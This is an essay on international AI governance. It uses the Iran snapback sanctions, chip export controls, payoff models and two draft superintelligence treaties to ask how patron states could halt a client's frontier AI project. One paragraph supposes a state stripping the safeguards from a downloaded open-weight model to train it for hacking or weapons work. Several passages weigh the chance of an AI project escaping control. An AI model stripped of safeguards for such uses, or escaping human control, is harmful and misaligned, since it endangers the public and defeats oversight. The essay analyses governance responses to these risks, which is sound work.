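China would lose little money by refusing Iran chips. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) notes that American export controls leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power than their American rivals. Every advanced chip sent to Iran is one that a Chinese company cannot use. There is little public evidence that China has sold AI chips to Iran, and the case that made news in December 2026 involved an American firm, Nvidia, whose chips had been linked to Iran's targeting of US bases (Stephen N R, *American chips, Iranian strikes*).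 If Iran can use American chips despite a war and a blockade, a Chinese refusal would reduce its supply without ending it.

Downloadable models bring in even less money from a client. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), a Chinese essay, explains that businesses and universities can run Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 on their own servers without paying license fees. The essay presents this as a challenge to American companies that keep their weights private and charge for access. China gains influence and market share worldwide from these models, but Iranian users add little to either.

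Beijing also wants credit for sharing AI with poorer countries. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Two weeks later, Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Iran had joined. Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin has said that Russia is ready to offer other countries its own AI solutions through the organization, according to RT.

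The best-documented AI cooperation between these patrons and their clients in 2026 aims to spread the technology. Refusing to supply a fellow member would embarrass Beijing. But the *Qiushi* essay promises developing countries computing power, training and "lightweight" applications, far less than a frontier project would need. China could keep that promise and still refuse to sell Iran a hundred thousand chips.

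### What joint action would cost China

China has a particular reason to avoid a joint ban on chips, because it is the main target of American chip controls. If Beijing endorsed withholding chips as a legitimate way to make AI safer, Washington could cite that to justify its restrictions on China. This is a problem of rhetoric more than principle, since China restricts its own exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced industries need. During the THAAD dispute it punished South Korea without admitting it, and it could deny a client chips in the same way, by holding up export paperwork or telling a manufacturer to find other customers.

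Recent agreements between Washington and Beijing cover the two powers' own AI systems, not those of third countries. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, a California institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI. On 20 November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but China's published record of their meeting contains little detail.

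Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not achievable for now. He expects each government to reduce AI risks when it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and wants the two to share methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". On this reasoning, a patron might stop supplying its client without joining any agreement, and its rivals might learn of the decision only by seeing shipments fall.

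Washington could instead offer China concessions in return for help. Beijing has been readier to restrain North Korea when it felt reassured about Taiwan, and over AI it would probably ask for looser chip controls. Sheehan wants the United States to refuse such trades, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. That objection is weaker when China's concession is to stop a shipment, which takes an order to a customs office rather than years of committed research. But looser controls would also speed up China's own frontier projects, so Washington might reduce the danger from a client's project while increasing the larger danger from China's.

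### Reworking the numbers

The invented example used earlier for nuclear pressure can show how these considerations combine. N is now the value the patron places on ending the AI project. The level of pressure (s), the harm from a collapse (C = 50) and the trade at stake (T = 1) are as before:

payoff = N × 0.3s − C × 0.2s² − T × s

If the client again ignores any pressure below 0.5, broad sanctions are worthwhile for the patron only when N is above 20, twice its original value of 10.

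Fear of losing control could in principle make up the difference. If a loss of control would cause the patron a harm of 200, the patron must believe that stopping the project would reduce the chance of this by more than 5 percentage points (0.05 × 200 = 10). If it thinks the reduction is 2 points, N rises only to 14 and the patron does nothing.

The relevant risk is the amount that stopping this one project would remove. Suppose the patron sees a 10 percent chance that some AI project, somewhere, will escape control, and thinks that ending its client's project would lower this to 9 percent. That reduction adds only 2 to N. A patron could be very alarmed about AI and still see little point in confronting its client, because its own companies and its rival's would still create most of the risk.

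A narrow measure such as withholding chips changes the calculation much more. Suppose it has the same chance of ending the project as broad sanctions but hardly threatens the government, so that the risk of collapse is 0.02s² instead of 0.2s². With N at its original 10:

payoff = 3s − s² − s = 2s − s²

The patron's net gain rises with pressure and reaches 1 at full pressure, so the patron would cut off its client completely even if it did not fear loss of control.

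| Measure | N | T | Best s | Chance the project ends | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sanctions | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Broad sanctions, patron much more alarmed | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% | 5% |
| Withholding chips | 10 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 2% |
| Withholding chips, large sales at stake | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Withholding chips, with another supplier | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, a second supplier replaces most of the missing chips, so the chance of ending the project falls from 0.3s to 0.1s. The patron would then lose sales and achieve little. It would also stay out if helping its rival meant a political loss of more than 1.

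The example suggests that governments trying to stop a client's project should put less effort into persuading the patron to share their alarm and more into finding measures that don't threaten the client's government. Such measures work only if the patron's sales are small and no one else will fill the gap. The equal 30 percent chance of success is also a guess. Unlike sanctions, withholding chips doesn't require the client to change its mind, but it doesn't affect chips the client already has.

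### A hypothetical Iranian project on Chinese chips

Suppose Iran bought tens of thousands of AI chips from China and began to train a frontier model. Finding the electricity would be difficult, since Iran has had frequent power cuts, but not impossible. Zhou Li describes a 75-megawatt center in Finland that can hold 60,000 chips. A reactor the size of the one at Bushehr, about 1,000 megawatts, could run a dozen such centers, though the leading American companies use far more than 60,000 chips.

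China would have good reasons to stop supplying the project. It would lose few sales, Iran's government could survive without the model, and Beijing would have no way to shut the system down if something went wrong. China could also enforce this decision more easily than a ban on Iranian oil, because many small refineries buy the oil but only a few large Chinese firms, above all Huawei, make advanced AI chips. Huawei is already under American sanctions, so the threat of more might not deter it, but it would follow an order from Beijing.

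Beijing might prefer to let other countries stop an Iranian AI project. Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear sites twice, and a large data center is harder to hide than a centrifuge hall because it needs so much power and cooling. China could condemn an attack on the data center and still benefit from it. It would resist a public resolution, especially while American officials talked of collapsing Iran's government. China's most likely contribution would be to quietly stop chip deliveries, perhaps after many of the chips had arrived.

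### A hypothetical Gulf project on American chips

Suppose a Gulf monarchy trained a frontier model on American chips, and China asked Washington to stop the project after a serious accident. The project would build on existing arrangements. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, more than 60 times that of the Finnish center. That November the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each.

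Washington could halt this project more easily than China could halt Iran's. American companies would run many of the data centers and could cut off access within hours, and the monarchy would still have its oil income and American protection without it. The main obstacles would be the large chip sales and the rivalry with China. American officials would probably see the project as part of their country's lead over China, which Trump has said he intends to keep, so a request from Beijing to halt it would look like an attempt to reduce that lead.

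The United States has already pressed a Gulf company, G42, over AI. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Washington feared then that American technology might leak to China. The episode shows that narrow pressure can work on a Gulf client, but not that Washington would apply it to prevent a loss of control over AI.

War makes American pressure less likely. Washington needs bases in the Gulf for its conflict with Iran, which has threatened American AI infrastructure (Stephen N R, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*). In the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's bomb because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A Gulf ruler could also threaten to buy from Huawei instead, though China's shortage of chips makes the threat less convincing for now.

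### A hypothetical project on downloadable weights

A client could start close to the frontier by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, removing its safeguards and training it further for hacking or weapons research. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, placed fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Zhou Li. The client would need chips to run and adapt the model, but far fewer than it would need to build one from scratch. Its engineers might know less than the original developers about keeping the model under control.

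The patron has very little leverage over the client here, because it cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. The best nuclear comparison is the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan stole, which kept spreading long after the theft. China might slow the work by refusing the client more chips or recalling any Chinese engineers.

Chinese experts have recognized the problem but have no good solution. The 2025 framework warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer point out that its only remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next. That would help users who inherit a defect by accident, but it would not stop a government from altering a model on purpose.

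China could instead require its companies to keep their most capable models private. This would not endanger any client's government, but China would have to give up the strategy that has won its companies users around the world. American and European companies also publish weights. Beijing would have to decide before each release, without knowing which client might misuse the model.

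## Rules meant to bind a patron in advance

A patron that would protect its client in a crisis might still promise beforehand to let other governments act. China and Russia did so in 2015, when they voted for Resolution 2231 and gave up for ten years the power to veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The resolution's snapback procedure was completed in September 2025, but both governments then declared that it had never begun.

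### How snapback got around the veto

The procedure had three steps:

1. Any state in the 2015 deal could notify the Security Council that it believed another was failing significantly to keep its commitments.
2. The notice started a 30-day clock, during which the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
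3. If no such resolution passed in time, the six earlier resolutions on Iran applied again.

The Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but could not block them. Britain, France or the United States could file a complaint and then veto the relief, even if the other fourteen members wanted to keep it.

But the resolution did not say who would decide whether a complaint was valid. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, including Britain, France and Germany, mainly because they thought a country outside the deal could not use its procedures. The Council's president declined to act, and the attempt failed without a veto.

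### Why Russia and China accepted it

In October 2025, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, put the responsibility on Iran. He said that Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister during the negotiations, had settled the procedure directly with his American counterpart, John Kerry, and that Russia had no reason to object to something Iran accepted. Zarif disputed this account.

The terms also required little of either patron. Snapback could restore only sanctions that both had already voted for. These sanctions spared Iran's oil exports and the Bushehr reactor, and Iran's government had withstood them for years, so they were well below the pressure ceiling. The arrangement would expire in October 2025. In return, China and Russia got a deal that made both an Iranian bomb and an American attack less likely. Washington was unlikely to agree to lift the UN sanctions if Russia could veto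 their return.

China and Russia could also expect that if anyone used snapback, it would be because Iran had cheated. Instead, the United States left the deal first, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. By 2025 Russia was using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, while the three European governments that could still use snapback were arming Ukraine. If Russia had kept its promise to accept snapback, it would have been siding with those governments against a military partner.

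### The return of the sanctions

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before snapback would have expired. Russia was due to preside over the Council in October, and a hostile president could have delayed the vote. The Europeans had offered to postpone snapback if Iran accounted for its highly enriched uranium, met its inspection obligations and resumed direct talks with Washington. According to the American statement at a Council meeting in March 2026, Iran rejected all three conditions (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026, an automatic transcript).

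South Korea, as Council president, submitted a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, five short of the nine votes it needed. On 26 September China and Russia proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more talks, and the same four countries voted in favor. The old sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, at midnight GMT. The UN Secretariat restored the sanctions committee's website and its list of sanctioned people and firms, according to the United Nations.

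### Two readings of the law

Russia's main argument is that the Europeans lost the right to complain because they broke the deal themselves. Its representative told the Council in March 2026 that they had failed to deliver the economic benefits Iran was due and had kept up sanctions pressure after October 2023, when the deal called for relief. The representative added that the Europeans had failed to take their complaint through a dispute process in Vienna first, as the deal required. If the notice was void, the September vote had no effect and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. China also calls the procedure legally flawed, and points out that the Council never agreed that the Europeans could use it.

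France and Britain answer that they did what Resolution 2231 required. They gave notice of serious Iranian breaches, the Council voted, and the sanctions relief lapsed. According to UN Transcripts, France told the Council in June 2026 that Iran had been violating the deal since 2019 while the Europeans kept applying their side. France added that Iran had passed up offers in 2021 and 2022, and that seven discussions with the Europeans up to the summer of 2025 had produced no result. The UN Secretariat and the IAEA treat the old resolutions as restored.

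The wording of Resolution 2231 favors the Europeans, because a participant need only notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. The text of the nuclear deal gives Russia some support, because the notice is supposed to describe good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The Europeans say they opened that process in 2020, and Russia says procedural gaps kept it from ever starting. Russia's argument about broken promises also resembles the one the Europeans made against the United States in 2020, although the United States had left the deal and the Europeans had not. Neither the resolution nor the deal gives a court the power to settle the disagreement.

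### What the restored sanctions still needed

Snapback reversed the effect of a veto only for the decision to restore sanctions. Almost everything that makes sanctions work after that still needed Russian and Chinese agreement.

| Step | What it needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the sanctions | No resolution to continue the relief | Restored in September 2025 |
| Holding a Council meeting | Nine votes, with no veto | Held over Russian and Chinese objections |
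| Committee reports, chair and experts | Agreement of all 15 members | Blocked |
| Renewing the panel of experts | A new resolution, open to veto | Vetoed in September 2026 |
| Enforcement at ports and banks | Action by each government | Rejected by Russia and China |

In March 2026 China and Russia blocked first the Security Council's program of work for the month and then the sanctions committee's 90-day report. When the United States, as Council president, called a meeting on the committee anyway, they forced a procedural vote and lost. The American representative argued that their formal objection to the report showed that the committee existed. That argument may be sound, but the report stayed blocked. The committee had, however, approved some exemption requests.

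The dispute then spread to the UN's other sanctions committees. European members would not agree on who should chair them unless the Iran committee got a chair too, and in June Russia's representative called this blackmail. In August, Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the Council had still not agreed on committee leaders for the year.

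On 9 September, the IAEA board decided to report Iran to the Council, its first such referral in twenty years (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). At the Council the next day, Bahrain, which Iran had attacked during the war, asked members to agree urgently on experts for the panel, The National reported.

Snapback had legally revived the panel of experts, but the panel's mandate would lapse on 26 September unless the Council passed a new resolution. On 17 September China and Russia vetoed a United States proposal to extend it for a year, with 11 members in favor and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Nichols (2026) notes in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council had already gone a year without a working panel because it could not agree on whom to appoint. China's ambassador,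 Fu Cong, said that forcing the sanctions through would damage the Council's unity and create obstacles to diplomacy, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026).

In response, Washington gave up on the panel and turned to appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that by 1 October Washington was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. One precedent is the monitoring team that eleven governments set up after Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot make Moscow or Beijing cooperate.

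### Would a cleaner case have gone better?

A defender of snapback could blame its failure to bind Russia and China on the circumstances. The United States had left the deal first and had bombed Iran two months before the Europeans complained, which gave Russia and China a grievance and a legal argument. They would have had fewer grounds to object if Iran alone had broken the deal.

China and Russia might not have enforced the sanctions even then. Nobody disputes that the sanctions on North Korea are in force, yet Russia has imported North Korean arms, and China's enforcement loosened after 2018. In both countries, enforcement has followed the government's wishes at the time more closely than the sanctions' legal status.

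Snapback could not make the patrons apply the sanctions, but it took away their power to release every other country from them. Without snapback, the UN sanctions would have ended for good in October 2025, and either patron could have vetoed new ones. Instead, Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly after the September veto that the sanctions were still "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). A government that wants to seize Iranian missile parts or freeze an Iranian account can therefore cite a UN resolution.

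### Two draft treaties on superintelligence

An AI agreement would face the same problem if a member's client state broke the rules. Two published drafts would ban everyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at MIRI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

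The two drafts differ mainly in who decides. Both would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what developers used for some near-leading models in mid-2025. Both would also move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored sites.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | 15 members, including the Security Council's five permanent members |
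| Decisions | By consensus, so either power can block | Mostly by majority, with no veto |
| Chips for non-members | Refused by default | Refused by default |
| Sanctions | The council may call for them | The council may call for them |
| Force | Any member may use it as a last resort | Any member may use it as a last resort |

Both drafts oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence projects in countries outside the agreement, though neither has a clause about a member that shields a client. The treaty draft also forbids members from helping with banned research, including by supplying chips. A patron that supplied its client with chips or obstructed action against it could therefore be in breach, but someone would have to rule that it was.

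Under the two-power draft, China would be one of the two judges of its own conduct. If a client state such as Iran joined, China could also block a surprise inspection there, because inspections need both powers' consent. But the draft also requires both powers' consent for some activities to go ahead. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. An international technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and either power can veto its decisions, so the United States could stop a shipment of Chinese chips to Iran.

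The resolution that China and Russia vetoed in September 2026 would have passed under the treaty draft, where 11 votes to 2 would have been enough. But an outvoted patron would face the same choice as under snapback, and could again declare the decision invalid and not enforce it. The two-power draft avoids this problem by requiring China's agreement, but this also lets China protect a client. That draft gives Russia no seat unless the founders add one, whereas the treaty draft would give it one vote of fifteen.

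Scher and colleagues expect the problem to be manageable because both powers would join only if they were very worried about superintelligence, and would then pressure everyone else. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. If it did, a patron would have little reason to shield a client's project. Their draft is weakest if one power's concern fades after signing, as Russia's interest in the Iran deal did.

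The clauses on force come closest to snapback, because the patron gives up its objection in advance. A member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project, inside or outside the agreement, would not need the council's permission to sabotage it by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center. The other members promise not to retaliate. In return, the attacker may not use the operation to seize territory or change the government, and must stop once the threat is gone.

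The clause might hold for Iran, since China and Russia stayed out of both wars against it without having promised to. For North Korea, it would conflict with the defense treaties both powers have signed. Like snapback, the clause also lacks an independent judge. The attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the council has two members and acts by consensus, the United States could block a finding against itself.

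### What might make a patron keep its word

Negotiators can reduce a patron's reluctance in several ways. Each can be judged by whether it would still work if the patron lost interest after signing.

Exemptions for civilian trade make a patron more willing to sign because they lower the risk of a collapse. The exemption for Bushehr helped win Russia's vote in 2006. But exemptions can also make the rule ineffective, as when China bought more North Korean coal under the "livelihood" exemption of 2016. Exempt uses are easier to separate from banned ones with AI chips than with coal, because a hospital or university can do a lot with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while a frontier developer uses tens of thousands. Both drafts leave groups of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside the monitored sites. A group that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, by Scher and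 colleagues' figures.

Patron-led enforcement would let China choose the timing and methods, so it could avoid anything that might bring down its client. When Beijing wanted North Korea's exports to fall in 2018, no one else could have cut them as fast. But this remedy depends entirely on the patron's continued interest, so outsiders need to see what it is doing. The UN panel on North Korea let them do so until Russia vetoed its renewal. Monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft would be harder to shut down, because the United States and China would each run their own verification and have the right to receive everything the technical body collects, with no annual vote needed to renew that right.

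Security guarantees to the client could make it less eager for a dangerous project and its patron less afraid of what would happen without the project. The drafts' ban on regime change is a weak guarantee. Iran would have trouble believing a stronger one from Washington, which left the 2015 deal while Iran was still keeping to its limits and later bombed Iran. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. A guarantee from China would be more believable, but Beijing has avoided promising to defend Iran, and such a promise might draw China into a war.

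Side payments work best if the patron receives them after it acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patron would lose 5 and gain 3 by acting against its client. A reward of 4 on signature would persuade it to sign. But in a crisis it would already have the reward and would lose 2 by acting, so it would do nothing. If it received the same 4 only after acting, it would gain 2 overall. Russia and China received most of their benefits from the 2015 deal at the start, and by 2025 they had little more to gain from honoring snapback.

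The country offering aid in return for restraint also has to be trustworthy. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States promised North Korea 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The oil arrived each year, often late, and neither reactor was finished. The freeze held until 2002, when Washington accused the North of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped.

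Controls at the source of supply depend least on the patron's later goodwill, as long as the patron is not the source. Scher and colleagues describe a narrow supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Governments could track each chip from the factory to a declared data center. If a client lost access to those chips, Russia could do little to replace them, but China could do more because it has its own chip industry. Controls on China's clients would therefore still need China's help.

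Manufacturers could also build the rule into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. This would reverse the default more fully than snapback did, because a client's data center would shut down without any action by its patron. They cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. China would also have to accept chips that Washington could help switch off, which it would probably refuse unless it had the same power over American ones.

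Even good controls on chips would weaken with time. The computation needed to train a model to a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,100 in two years. Both drafts therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods. Such research may take only a few people and ordinary computers, and stopping it in a client state would again depend on the local police and on a patron willing to press them.
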